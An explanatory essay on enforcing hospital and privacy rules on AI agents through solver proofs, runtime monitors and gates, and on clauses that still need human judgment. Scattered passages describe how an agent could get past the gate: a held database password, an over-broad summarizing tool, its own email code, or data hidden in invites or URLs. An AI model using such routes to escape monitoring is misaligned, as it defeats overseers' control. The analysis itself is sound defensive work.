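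AWS gives an example of a mistake this can catch. A shop's agent is allowed to give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An administrator changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded, now qualifies, even though the new rule is longer and seems stricter. The analysis compares the two versions and labels the new one "more permissive".

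The analysis cannot check whether a rule matches what the administrator wanted. A refund limit of $5,000 drafted in place of $500 passes because it has no logical fault, like a mistyped tax rate in CUTECat. AWS reports that feedback from the solver significantly improves the accuracy of the drafted rules, but gives no figures.

The source of the facts in a request also matters. In the discount example, the customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity and product type. The gateway can refuse values outside the permitted range, but it cannot catch a false value inside it. For clause A, the hospital should therefore take each document's type from the records system, never from the agent's tool call.

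Clause C caps daily payments to one recipient. Cedar does not remember earlier requests, so other software has to add up the day's payments to that recipient and include the total in the request. The solver can then prove that the rules refuse any payment that would take the stated total over the cap, but it cannot prove that the total is correct.

### Two ways to separate duties

Clause B, which bars the person who requests a payment from approving it, is a rule about events, but much of it can still be checked in advance. A program can check its static form just by comparing the list of requesters with the list of approvers. The check takes more work if the hospital wants a stronger guarantee, such as that no three employees together hold every permission needed to create a supplier, request a payment, approve it and release it. With 200 employees, a program that tried every group of three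 would have to examine about 1.3 million groups.

In Cedar, the dynamic form could be a rule that forbids approving a payment if the approver is the person recorded as its requester. Before the system runs, a solver can prove that no permit rule overrides this one. The proof covers only the rule, so the gate still has to compare the approver's name with the recorded requester's during the run.

The static form is less flexible, but it has an advantage when records are wrong. A clerk without the approver role cannot approve her own payment even if the software recorded someone else as the requester.

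An agent makes wrong records more likely. Suppose Maria, a clerk, tells the agent to prepare a payment, and the payment system records the agent as the requester. Maria can then approve the payment herself, because the recorded requester and the approver are different. The hospital has followed the rule as coded but defeated its purpose. To prevent this, the software has to record whom the agent was acting for, and the rule has to compare that person with the approver.

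### Checking infrastructure before it exists

Policy as code can also govern how an organization sets up its computers. Many engineering teams describe their servers, storage and networks in text files. A tool such as Terraform compares these files with what is already running and produces a plan, which lists the changes it would make. Before Terraform makes the changes, Open Policy Agent can check the plan against rules written in Rego. For example, a rule might forbid public access to any storage folder holding patient data. If the plan breaks a rule, the deployment stops.

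This is a static check, but usually a simpler one than the proof for clause A. The program examines one particular plan, so it can read the values without a solver. An engineer can combine the two methods by having the program extract an access policy from the plan and pass it to a solver. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes this as the most valuable use of formal methods in the cloud, because it catches an error before anyone can exploit it.

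However, a plan omits values that the cloud provider assigns only when it creates a resource, and changes that an engineer may later make to settings by hand. AWS therefore also runs Zelkova after deployment, whenever a customer creates a resource or changes its policy.

### Checking a workflow against regulations

Access rules apply to one request at a time, but many legal duties concern the order of steps. Business process researchers have developed a way to check these duties at the design stage, an approach Governatori and Sadiq called compliance by design. *Modeling Control Objectives for Business Process Compliance* (Sadiq, Governatori and Namiri, 2007) is an early paper in this field. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) describes Regorous, a checker built on this approach.

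The method needs a model of the process and a formal version of the duties. The model is a network of tasks with choices and parallel branches, and each task carries a note of what is true after it. For example, after the task "send records", the statement "answered" is true. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, define each obligation by three things: a trigger that starts it, a requirement, and a deadline that ends it. There are two types:

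- An achievement obligation requires something to become true at some point between trigger and deadline. Clause E fits this type. The trigger is the arrival of a records request, the requirement is an answer, and the deadline is the end of day 30.
- A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true the whole time. Clause D fits if the process locks the patient's file when she withdraws consent. The file then has to stay locked until she signs a new authorization.

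A process is fully compliant if every route through it satisfies every obligation. It is partially compliant if at least one route does, so staff could follow the rules, but the process does not ensure that they do.

A process with 20 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a million possible routes. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a method that avoids going through them one at a time. It represents the process as a tree of nested blocks and combines results from the smallest blocks upwards. Its running time is polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than the number of routes. But the method works only if each part of an obligation is a single statement or its negation, such as "answered" or "not locked".

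Proving full compliance becomes coNP-complete if obligations can contain compound conditions, such as "consent is on file, or the request comes from a court and a lawyer has approved it". A single route through the process that breaks an obligation would disprove compliance. Such a route is easy to verify once found, but no known method always finds one quickly. In a 2021 paper, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete even with only one obligation that applies throughout the process.

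The proof starts with any logical formula and builds a process with one choice for each variable, where one branch makes the variable true and the other makes it false. Each route through the process then corresponds to one combination of values. The only obligation is that the formula must stay true, so the process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true under every combination. A fast method for checking full compliance would therefore also be a fast method for recognizing formulas that are always true, a problem long known to be coNP-complete.

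Such results describe the worst case, and Zelkova's record shows that solvers can do well on everyday examples of problems believed to be even harder. Two other restrictions may matter more to the hospital. The models in these papers contain no loops, so each task happens at most once, but a real clerk may have to ask a patient for identification three times. The papers also treat the end of the process as a deadline for every obligation, so none remains open, but a real records request can stay open for weeks with nobody working on it.

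### What has to be true outside the proof

A proof about permissions depends on correct attributes. Suppose a therapist saves her session notes as an ordinary letter. The rules still forbid the agent from opening anything labelled as psychotherapy notes, and the proof of clause A is still valid, but the agent can read these notes. Outside the solver, the hospital can reduce this risk by treating unlabelled documents as restricted and checking samples of the labels.

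The proof also assumes that every request goes through the check. AWS limits its claim to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If the agent's software also holds a database password, it can bypass the gateway and read the notes directly. A less obvious route is a permitted tool with wider access than the agent. If the tool summarizes a patient's entire file, for example, the agent can receive the content of the notes without opening them. Before relying on the proof, the hospital needs to list the agent's passwords and connections, and what each permitted tool can access.

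Proofs about workflows require a fixed set of routes, but an agent chooses its own. AWS argues that hard-coded workflows are not a general solution for agents because they remove the flexibility that people use language models for. The proof of clause A avoids this limitation because it covers every request the agent could make, in any order. For rules about the order of steps, the hospital could keep the payment steps in a fixed process that the agent can start but not alter, and prove the order for that part alone.

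## The case for monitoring what a system does while it runs

Only part of an office agent's work follows a fixed process like the one for payments. To answer a records request, the agent may search several databases, ask another agent for help and redraft its letter twice, in an order nobody chose beforehand. Researchers in runtime verification therefore check the trace, which is the sequence of steps the system actually takes.

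One reason researchers give for runtime monitoring is that static methods can require too much computation. The number of situations these methods have to examine can grow exponentially with the size of the software, a problem called state explosion. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, suggests splitting a large requirement into parts, proving some of them before deployment and monitoring the rest.

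They also define a policy as a set of acceptable traces, and a system complies if its whole trace belongs to the set. For example, Clause D forbids the agent to send anything after the patient withdraws consent. If she withdraws on Tuesday, sending a letter on Wednesday is a violation, even though sending the same letter on Monday would have been lawful.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines two classes of policy. P is the set of acceptable traces. Every trace is infinite, which keeps the mathematics simple, and a system that stops counts as repeating its last state forever.

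- P is a safety property if every unacceptable trace reaches a point that no continuation can repair. In symbols, if a trace σ is not in P, there is a number i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β, where σᵢ means the first i steps of σ.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace can still turn out well. For every finite trace α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

Clause D is a safety property because nothing the agent does after sending the forbidden letter can make the trace acceptable. "Every records request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, since an answer could still arrive however long the patient has waited.

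Many rules combine safety and liveness requirements. Suppose no document may leave the hospital until a supervisor signs, and the supervisor must eventually sign. Sending a document before the signature irreparably violates the first requirement, but a later signature can always still satisfy the second. Alpern and Schneider proved that every set of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the hospital can in principle split any such rule and handle the parts separately.

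Some requirements depend on how a system's possible traces compare with each other, so they don't define a set of acceptable traces. Suppose an agent must not reveal to strangers whether somebody is a patient, and it answers an inquiry with "we cannot help". Whether this reveals anything depends on what the agent would have replied if the facts had been different. A monitor that reads only one trace doesn't have that information, so it cannot check the requirement exactly.

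### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the program

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked what a monitor can achieve if it reads a program's steps one at a time and can intervene only by terminating the program before a forbidden step. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read" and permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it permits every step except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

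Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor reads a single trace, so the policy must judge each trace by itself.
2. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore cannot let an unacceptable trace continue in the hope that a later step will put it right. Every beginning of an acceptable trace must itself be acceptable.
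3. The monitor acts at a definite step, so every violation must show after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The rule that every request eventually gets an answer fails the second condition. If the monitor allows a trace with an open request, the program may stop there and the patient never gets an answer. If the monitor doesn't allow it, it has to terminate the program whenever a request arrives, so the patient doesn't get an answer in that case either.

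Schneider's example from online commerce shows how much of a rule a monitor can enforce by halting a system. After a customer pays, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service. But it cannot make the seller provide the service, because a seller who does nothing never takes a forbidden step.

The monitor must also recognize every action the rule covers. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An office agent could send patient data by email, in a calendar invitation, or inside the address of a web page it requests.

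A monitor that immediately terminates every program enforces every safety property, but it is not useful. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore sets two requirements. A monitor is sound if every trace it lets out complies with the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of traces that already comply. An unsound monitor misses violations, while one that lacks transparency can refuse compliant actions, producing false blocks.

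### Holding actions back, and why that often fails

Ligatti and colleagues also gave monitors more powers. Some can drop a single action and let the program continue, and others can insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can do both, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

By holding back actions, an edit automaton can enforce policies beyond safety properties. For example, a rule may require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. When the program tries to pay, the automaton keeps the payment in memory and lets the program continue as if the money had been sent. It releases the payment and the confirmation only if the confirmation comes, so an outside observer sees only compliant behavior.

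The method works only while the program can continue without the real effects of the action. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, quote a later paper by Ligatti's group that uses email as an example. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to send it, because the reply has to come from someone who received the email. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them. They class sending an email as an action the monitor can suppress but not insert.

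The gate around an AI agent often has to deal with actions like these. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the payment rule to show the difference. The gate must decide before the payment takes effect and cannot reverse it afterwards. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the trace violates the rule, but if it blocks the payment, it interferes with the compliant trace "pay, confirm". Therefore, no gate can be both sound and transparent for this rule, although an edit automaton can.

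The hospital can sometimes avoid the problem by reversing the order. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. This works if the confirmation is a manager's approval, but not if it is the supplier's receipt, which arrives only after payment. In that case the hospital can monitor for missing receipts and chase them. Cassar calls this runtime adaptation, since it limits the damage of a violation without preventing it.

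### What a gate can enforce, and a cap on payments

Ray's Theorem 1 describes exactly which policies a gate can enforce. The gate decides from the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that it can look up. The theorem assumes that these facts are always correct and that at least one trace complies with the policy. A gate can then enforce the policy, soundly and transparently, if and only if two conditions hold:

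- The policy is a safety property.
- A simple machine can tell from any finite trace whether the policy still holds. The machine has a finite set of control states, a fixed number of memory slots, and counters for the things it tracks, such as the recipients of payments.

The second condition is this strict because the kind of gate Ray studies is itself such a machine. If the gate can be any program, the condition only requires that some algorithm can always tell whether the policy still holds.

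One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the machine alongside the agent and refuses exactly those actions that would break the policy. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then the policy forbids some trace even though each finite prefix of it could still be continued into an acceptable trace. A transparent gate has to allow each step of the forbidden trace, so it allows the whole trace.

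Clause C, the daily cap on payments to one recipient, meets both conditions. Suppose the cap is 1,000 and the agent proposes three transfers to the same supplier on one day:

| Proposed transfer | Already paid today | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | Allow |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | Allow |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Refuse |

The refused transfer does not count, so the total stays at 900 and a later transfer of 50 would pass. The gate needs to keep only one number for each recipient and day, not the whole trace, and it needs a clock that the agent cannot alter. It could also cut the third transfer to 90 instead of refusing it. Ray shows that letting gates replace actions in this way does not let them enforce any additional policies, though it may allow more useful work.

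Suppose the total is 900 and two agents each propose a payment of 80 at the same time. If the gate checks both against 900 before recording either, it approves both and the total reaches 1,060. To prevent this, the gate has to handle payments to the same recipient one at a time, or reserve the amount as soon as it approves a payment.

Clause D needs even less memory. The gate stores whether each patient has withdrawn consent and blocks all sending for those who have. A new authorization resets the patient's entry.

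The theorem assumes correct facts, which limits its use in practice. Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A gate can check the recipient against a list, but detecting personal data in a free-text message requires a classifier, which can make mistakes that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

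Clause E requires the hospital to answer records requests within 30 days. Without the deadline it would be a liveness property, since an answer at any time would comply. The deadline makes it a safety property, because once 30 days have passed without an answer, nothing that happens later can make the trace compliant. Ligatti and colleagues class a similar rule as a mixture of safety and liveness, since in their model a program can end before the deadline without fulfilling its duty. This makes little difference to the hospital, because its deadline still applies after the software stops.

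Schneider noticed that a halting monitor cannot enforce a real-time deadline, even though the policy is a safety property, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the deadline is 30 of the program's own steps, terminating the program also stops the count, but if it is 30 days, termination guarantees that no answer will come.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this point into the theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it cannot. A tick of the clock is only observable. Their two examples show what follows:

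- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor observes the failure, counts the ticks and refuses any login that comes too early. It can enforce this rule because the violation would be a login, which it controls.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the trace is still acceptable, so the monitor has to accept it. The next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor has no way to refuse a tick.

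Basin and colleagues therefore also require that every violation of a safety property become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent. Clause D meets this requirement. The patient's withdrawal is only observable, and no monitor should be able to prevent it, but the gate controls the sending that would break the rule.

Whether clause C passes depends on how the hospital pays its bills, because the cap covers payments by both people and software. If a clerk can also pay suppliers through the bank's website, the monitor may detect her payment in the bank's records but cannot stop it. The gate can still block the agent's transfers, but it cannot guarantee that payments stay within the cap unless the hospital routes the clerk's payments through it too.

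Clause E fails the test however the hospital arranges its software if the monitor can only block actions, because someone or something has to produce an answer before the deadline. To enforce the clause, the monitor must also be able to cause an action.

### A clause written in temporal logic

To monitor clause E, a program needs a precise version of it. Many researchers in this field use metric first-order temporal logic. With time measured in days, the basic clause is:

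□ ∀p ∀r. (Request(p, r) → ◇[0,30] Answer(p, r))

The symbols mean the following:

- Request(p, r) is the event that patient p submits records request r, and Answer(p, r) is the event that the hospital answers it.
- ∀p ∀r means "for every patient p and every request r". These variables make the logic first-order, so one formula covers every patient.
- → means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold too".
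- ◇ means "now or at some later time". The interval [0,30] limits this to the next 30 days, and such intervals make the logic metric.
- □ means "at every moment", so the rule applies whenever a request arrives.

The formula omits the legal extension. With the extension included, the part after the arrow becomes ◇[0,60] Answer(p, r) ∧ ◇[0,30] (Answer(p, r) ∨ Explain(p, r)), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The hospital must then answer within 60 days, and within 30 days it must either answer or explain.

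The most useful operator for clause D is S, or "since". The condition ¬Withdraw(p) S Consent(p) holds if patient p has consented and has not withdrawn since. It depends only on the past, so a gate can evaluate it before a letter goes out.

When a rule depends on future events, a monitor may have to wait to determine whether an action complied. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. In the paper's version, a bank may disclose a customer's personal information to an outside company if it has already notified the customer or does so within 30 days. If the bank has not sent notice by the time of the disclosure, the monitor may have to wait the full 30 days to determine whether the bank complied, when it is too late to prevent the disclosure. The bank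 could block every disclosure made without prior notice, but this would block some that the law permits.

Chowdhury and colleagues also made monitoring faster. Their program searches the stored log only when it can't use a running summary of past events. On artificial traces, it checked HIPAA rules up to 6.5 times as fast as searching the log alone, and rules from the banking law up to 1.5 times as fast.

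The logic can also express parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) formalized the parts they found a monitor could check, ran an existing monitoring program on industry logs, and detected actual violations.

### Enforcing the GDPR at run time

Finding violations in a log doesn't prevent them. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023) built a system that keeps web applications within a formal version of the law while they run. It covers consent, purpose, and people's rights to see, correct and erase their data and to restrict or object to its use.

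The system attaches a tag to each piece of personal data that a user enters, and the tag follows the data through every calculation. When the application tries to output something, the system reports which tagged data influenced it and for what purpose. A separate program compares this with the policy and orders the system to suppress or cause particular events. For this to work, the researchers had to say what the enforcing program may do with each type of event:

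- It can only observe users' actions, such as giving consent or asking for erasure.
- It can suppress the use of data.
- It can cause the application to erase or correct data, give a user access, or notify another company of an erasure.

The GDPR requires erasure without undue delay and normally within one month. Suppose a user asks a website to delete her address. The enforcing program can order the deletion at once or wait until a chosen day, up to day 30. Either way, it orders the system to find every table entry with the relevant tag and delete it or reset it to a default. If the application has shared the address with another company, the system notifies that company. Hublet and colleagues suggest immediate deletion may be closer to the spirit of "without undue delay", but they give a formula for each reading because the wording is open to interpretation.

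These lists of powers are part of the policy. Basin, Hublet and colleagues point out in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (2025) that a program could satisfy "no use without consent" by forging a record of consent whenever the application uses data. The policy must therefore allow the program to suppress the use but never to cause the consent. Their newer tools check before the system runs whether the available powers are enough to enforce a given formula. Two of these tools can also act shortly before a deadline, even if nothing else is happening in the system.

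Hublet and colleagues tested their system on a microblogging site, a conference manager and a health-records manager. On a laptop, requests took at most about ten times as long as in versions without privacy enforcement. Requests for pages and actions of normal size took less than 75 milliseconds in total, most of it spent waiting for the enforcing program's decision. The application's own computation added at most 10 milliseconds. The 2025 paper gives 10 milliseconds as the overhead of the whole system, but that figure leaves out most of the waiting. Even 75 milliseconds would hardly matter for an AI agent, because its language model often takes seconds to choose a step.

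The results are encouraging, but the system relies on information from applications that it cannot check. An application may use data without consent if it claims another legal ground, such as a contract. The system records the claim and allows the use, because the researchers saw no way to automatically check whether the claim is valid. The application also states the purpose of each output, so a developer can get around a user's refusal of marketing by labeling it "service".

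The formula itself can also be wrong. Hublet and colleagues found that the earlier formula by Arfelt and colleagues let any user's consent justify the use of someone else's data. They also found that an application could override a person's objection by claiming the same legal ground again.

On a public list of GDPR penalties, 66% of the violations involve articles that the system addresses at least in part. The researchers treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the system's coverage. Another 10% of cases cite data minimization, the GDPR's counterpart to clause G. The researchers consider that principle impossible to monitor. Judging whether a disclosure was larger than necessary requires asking whether a smaller one would have served the purpose, and the trace doesn't contain that alternative.

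Clause E is harder to enforce than erasure because the action is harder to automate. Software can delete a database entry correctly without human help, but if it automatically mailed a patient's file on day 29, it might include the wrong pages or send them to an impostor. The hospital would do better to have the monitor take less risky steps, such as assigning the request to a clerk on day 15 and alerting a manager on day 25. These steps make a timely answer much more likely but do not guarantee one.

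### Agent policies as functions of the path

Kaptein and colleagues apply the same view to AI agents, arguing that a policy should, in general, be a function π(A, P, s, Σ). A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path it has taken so far, s is the step it proposes, and Σ is a record that all the organization's agents share. The function returns the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor who repeats the calculation gets the same result.

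Ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. Because it ignores the path, it cannot catch a leak made up of steps that are each permitted. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes some paths less likely but doesn't prevent the agent from taking them, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

Their information-barrier example shows why the function needs Σ. A financial firm has one agent on its advisory side and another on its trading side, and must keep certain information apart. The advisory agent has permission to read confidential data about a pending deal, and does so. It then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information that the advisory agent should not hold alongside the deal data. Neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone. A gate can stop the delegation only if the shared record shows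 that the advisory agent has read the deal data. If it does, the policy returns 1 for any step that involves the other side of the barrier.

This policy is stricter than its purpose requires. After reading the deal data, the advisory agent could not ask the trading agent when a meeting starts. Schneider observed the same about older systems. No monitor can enforce "no information flows" exactly, so monitors described as doing so enforce a stronger rule. The firm therefore has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

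Kaptein and colleagues expect such policies to need little computation. Most require only a few stored values, such as whether a person has approved the task or the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, and the gate can update these at every step. For two policies with scores of a and b, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one violation as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is correct if the two risks are independent. If both policies describe nearly the same risk and each returns 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 when the real probability is close to 0.5. Policies that return only 0 or 1 avoid this problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be of this type.

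The paper is explicitly conceptual and reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence of how many leaks such policies would stop or how much legitimate work they would block. It also leaves open what happens when an agent can write and execute code. Such an agent could write its own email function and send messages outside the path that the policies examine.

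## The case for leaving some clauses to human judgment

Clause G lets the hospital's agent disclose only the minimum necessary. A solver can examine every request the agent could make, and a monitor can follow every step it takes, but neither can determine how much of a patient's file an insurer needs. Some legal theorists think many clauses likewise need a person to decide how they apply to each case. Part of their argument is that ordinary words do not settle every case in advance. The rest is about who has the power to decide what a rule means, and whether the people it affects can dispute the decision.

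### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled cases, since otherwise nobody could use it to communicate. Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which resemble the settled ones in some ways and differ in others. Examining a toy car more closely won't reveal whether the rule covers it, so somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences.

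Hart later called this feature of words their open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. It is different from ambiguity. A drafter who notices that "unless" has two possible readings can choose one and rewrite the sentence. But no rewriting can settle every future case of "vehicle", because people keep inventing new kinds of vehicle. A city that had listed every kind in 1958 would still have had to decide about electric scooters.

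Deduction cannot settle whether the ban covers toy cars. A program can derive that it does if someone supplies the premise that a toy car is a vehicle, but that premise is the point in dispute. Hart therefore argued that if decisions in the penumbra are rational, they must be rational without being logically conclusive. For example, a judge might reason that the ban protects pedestrians and that a toy car endangers nobody.

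The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his argument that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. In Fuller's counterexample, local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but people don't ban vehicles from parks to keep out memorials. If Fuller is right, even the core cases require someone to consider what the rule is for, and a program could not safely apply any clause written in ordinary words.

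Hart's view leaves more room for automation. According to course notes from Pomona College, he accused the legal realists of exaggerating how often judges have to make choices. Most laws apply clearly, which is why people can follow them fairly easily. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, adds that law as we know it could not exist unless large numbers of people could understand general standards without further direction. Fuller's war memorial example shows that a clear case can have the wrong result. But such cases are uncommon, and a city can handle them by letting people apply for an exception, so the example is a stronger objection to a gate with no appeal than to gates in general.

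### Rules, standards and discretion

Legislators can choose how much to leave open. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, so drivers have to estimate what speed is reasonable, and a court decides afterwards.

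Rules typically take more work to write than standards but less work to apply, both for the people who must follow them and for the courts. Suppose doctors and lawyers need 100 hours to write the list of fields that the agent may send to insurers, and a clerk needs 20 minutes to judge one request without a list. If using the list takes almost no time, it saves work after about 300 requests. A list for requests that arrive twice a year would probably never save enough time to justify writing it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends under a rule than under a standard if they can find out more easily what the rule requires.

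He also separates when a command's content is decided from how complex it is. A rule can be as detailed as its writers like. The hospital could write 40 lists for 40 kinds of request, so some of the crudeness people complain about comes from rules being short. But even a long rule can only use distinctions its writers thought of, whereas a person applying a standard can respond to a fact nobody expected.

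Some clauses leave the decision open on purpose, often with a phrase such as "the Minister may". The British Nationality Act allows the minister to extend a time limit but does not require it, so two ministers could decide the same case differently and both act lawfully. A program can check that the right official made the decision within the legal limits, but it cannot calculate what the decision should be.

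Clause F involves discretion as well as a belief. This HIPAA provision permits the hospital to send records about a suspicious death to the police but does not require it to. If the agent automatically sent the file whenever a doctor recorded a suspicion, the hospital would be deciding all future cases before knowing anything about them.

Officials who deal with the public use discretion too. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, cites Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", such as benefits staff and police officers. Lipsky argued that even if they handle most cases by category, they must stay open to the possibility that someone needs flexible treatment. Diver's example of losing this flexibility is Universal Credit, a digitized British welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the system's rules differed from the legislation.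 Staff also could not work around some of the errors, for instance by accepting a claim early where that would have been fair.

The charity thought that more careful design could have avoided some of the problems, and did not blame digitization itself. A rigid system also does not necessarily remove discretion. Diver warns that staff may quietly bypass it to get workable results, which makes their decisions harder to oversee.

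### Executing a rule and contesting its meaning

Someone has to interpret a written law before it can be applied. Diver, writing for COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, argues that this gap between text and action protects people because it lets them find mistakes and dispute what the law requires. Code that enforces a law has no such gap. It applies one interpretation as soon as it runs, and the person affected may not realize that others exist. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism* contrasts code with legal systems that rely on delay, flexible interpretation and remedies after the event. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, from its study of text-driven law, argues that the need to interpret texts created both a need for final decisions and the ability to contest them.

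In a 2022 keynote that COHUBICOL published, Mireille Hildebrandt gave the example of a hospital in the EU that wants to use old treatment records for scientific research. Article 5 of the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the data. Article 6 lists five criteria for judging whether a new purpose is compatible, including the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the patient. The text leaves unclear whether research must also meet these criteria. EU data protection authorities seemed to favor considering them, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question, once a suitable case reached it.

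A programmer encoding the GDPR cannot wait for that case and has to give one article priority or combine the two. Every hospital that uses the code will then follow the same reading. Hildebrandt objects that the final decision on such questions belongs to a court. She thinks this conflict was probably unintended, but notes that legislation is often a compromise and that the GDPR might never have passed if legislators had had to resolve every such problem.

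Adding a human reviewer does not fully meet the objection. Diver points out that the people who write the code would still choose its interpretation and decide which cases go to a human. For example, the hospital office that configures the agent's gate decides which disclosures a reviewer sees. Patients need some way to find out about the list for insurers and, if they think it is too generous, to challenge it before someone outside that office.

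This argument applies mainly to code that enforces rules or gives people answers they treat as authoritative. Diver accepts that other uses of rules as code could strengthen legal protection. Hildebrandt acknowledges that the practice could make government more transparent, because agencies already rely on internal rules that outsiders often cannot see. A gate's refusal may even be easier to contest than a clerk's if the gate identifies the clause and the clerk gives no explanation. Much depends on whether anyone can reverse the result. A patient who is wrongly refused her records can appeal and get them a week later, but an appeal cannot undo the “disclosure” of her diagnosis to an insurer.

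### Replacing a standard with something a program can check

Even if some cases need judgment, most are routine, and an organization can often replace a standard with something easier to check:

- A threshold sets a number, such as 55 miles an hour in place of "a reasonable speed".
- A proxy is a fact that is easy to check and usually accompanies the one that matters. For example, the park could ban wheeled machines with motors.
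- A safe harbor lists conduct that always complies. Conduct outside the list may also comply, but someone has to judge it under the standard.

Each substitute produces errors. The park's proxy would admit rickshaws and helicopters that land on skids, and it would keep out a child's large battery-powered car. According to the Pomona notes, critics expect the same three results from applying a definition literally. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it forbids harmless conduct and underinclusive if it permits harmful conduct. A program can therefore apply a rule perfectly and still make both kinds of mistake about the rule's purpose.

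Under HIPAA, the hospital's standard protocol for routine disclosures works much like a safe harbor. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 requests a month and 900 fit its list. If a program handles those 900, the hospital saves 300 hours of review a month, at 20 minutes per request. If a sample suggests that 2% of these disclosures include a field the insurer did not need, that is about 18 excessive disclosures a month. The hospital can then accept that number or split the list into more specific ones. A regulator might still find the list too generous, because the hospital cannot declare its own protocol lawful.

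Clause F is harder to replace. The hospital could flag every death within a day of admission, but a flag does not show what anyone at the hospital suspects. A person has to supply that fact, but a program can at least remove the need for it when it makes no difference.

### Dividing one clause between a program and a person

The audit algorithm of Garg and colleagues, which they call "reduce", settles what it can from the log and leaves the rest for later. To see how it works, suppose the hospital extends clause F slightly. Records may go to the police if the patient has died and the hospital suspects a crime, or if a court has ordered the disclosure. For each patient q whose records went to the police, the policy requires:

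(Died(q) ∧ Suspicion(q)) ∨ CourtOrder(q)

The check has four steps:

1. The program searches the log for every disclosure to the police.
2. For each disclosure, it replaces a condition with "true" or "false" if the log settles it, and otherwise leaves the condition in place.
3. It simplifies the result. For example, "true and X" becomes X, "false and X" becomes false, and "true or X" becomes true.
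4. It returns what is left, together with the original policy for any disclosures not yet in the log.

Suppose the log contains four disclosures. The log does not record beliefs, so whether there was any suspicion is unknown in all four cases. The legal office has not yet reported whether a court made an order about Dunn.

| Patient | Died | Court order | Suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
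| Adams | True | False | Unknown | Suspicion(Adams) |
| Baker | False | True | Unknown | True (complied) |
| Cole | False | False | Unknown | False (violation) |
| Dunn | True | Unknown | Unknown | Suspicion(Dunn) ∨ CourtOrder(Dunn) |

The program settles Baker's and Cole's cases without the auditor having to ask anyone about suspicion. Cole was alive and no court had ordered the disclosure, so a doctor's opinion would make no difference. The auditor has one question left about Adams. Either of two facts would justify the disclosure in Dunn's case, and the auditor should ask the legal office first, because if there was a court order, nobody has to reconstruct what the doctors suspected.

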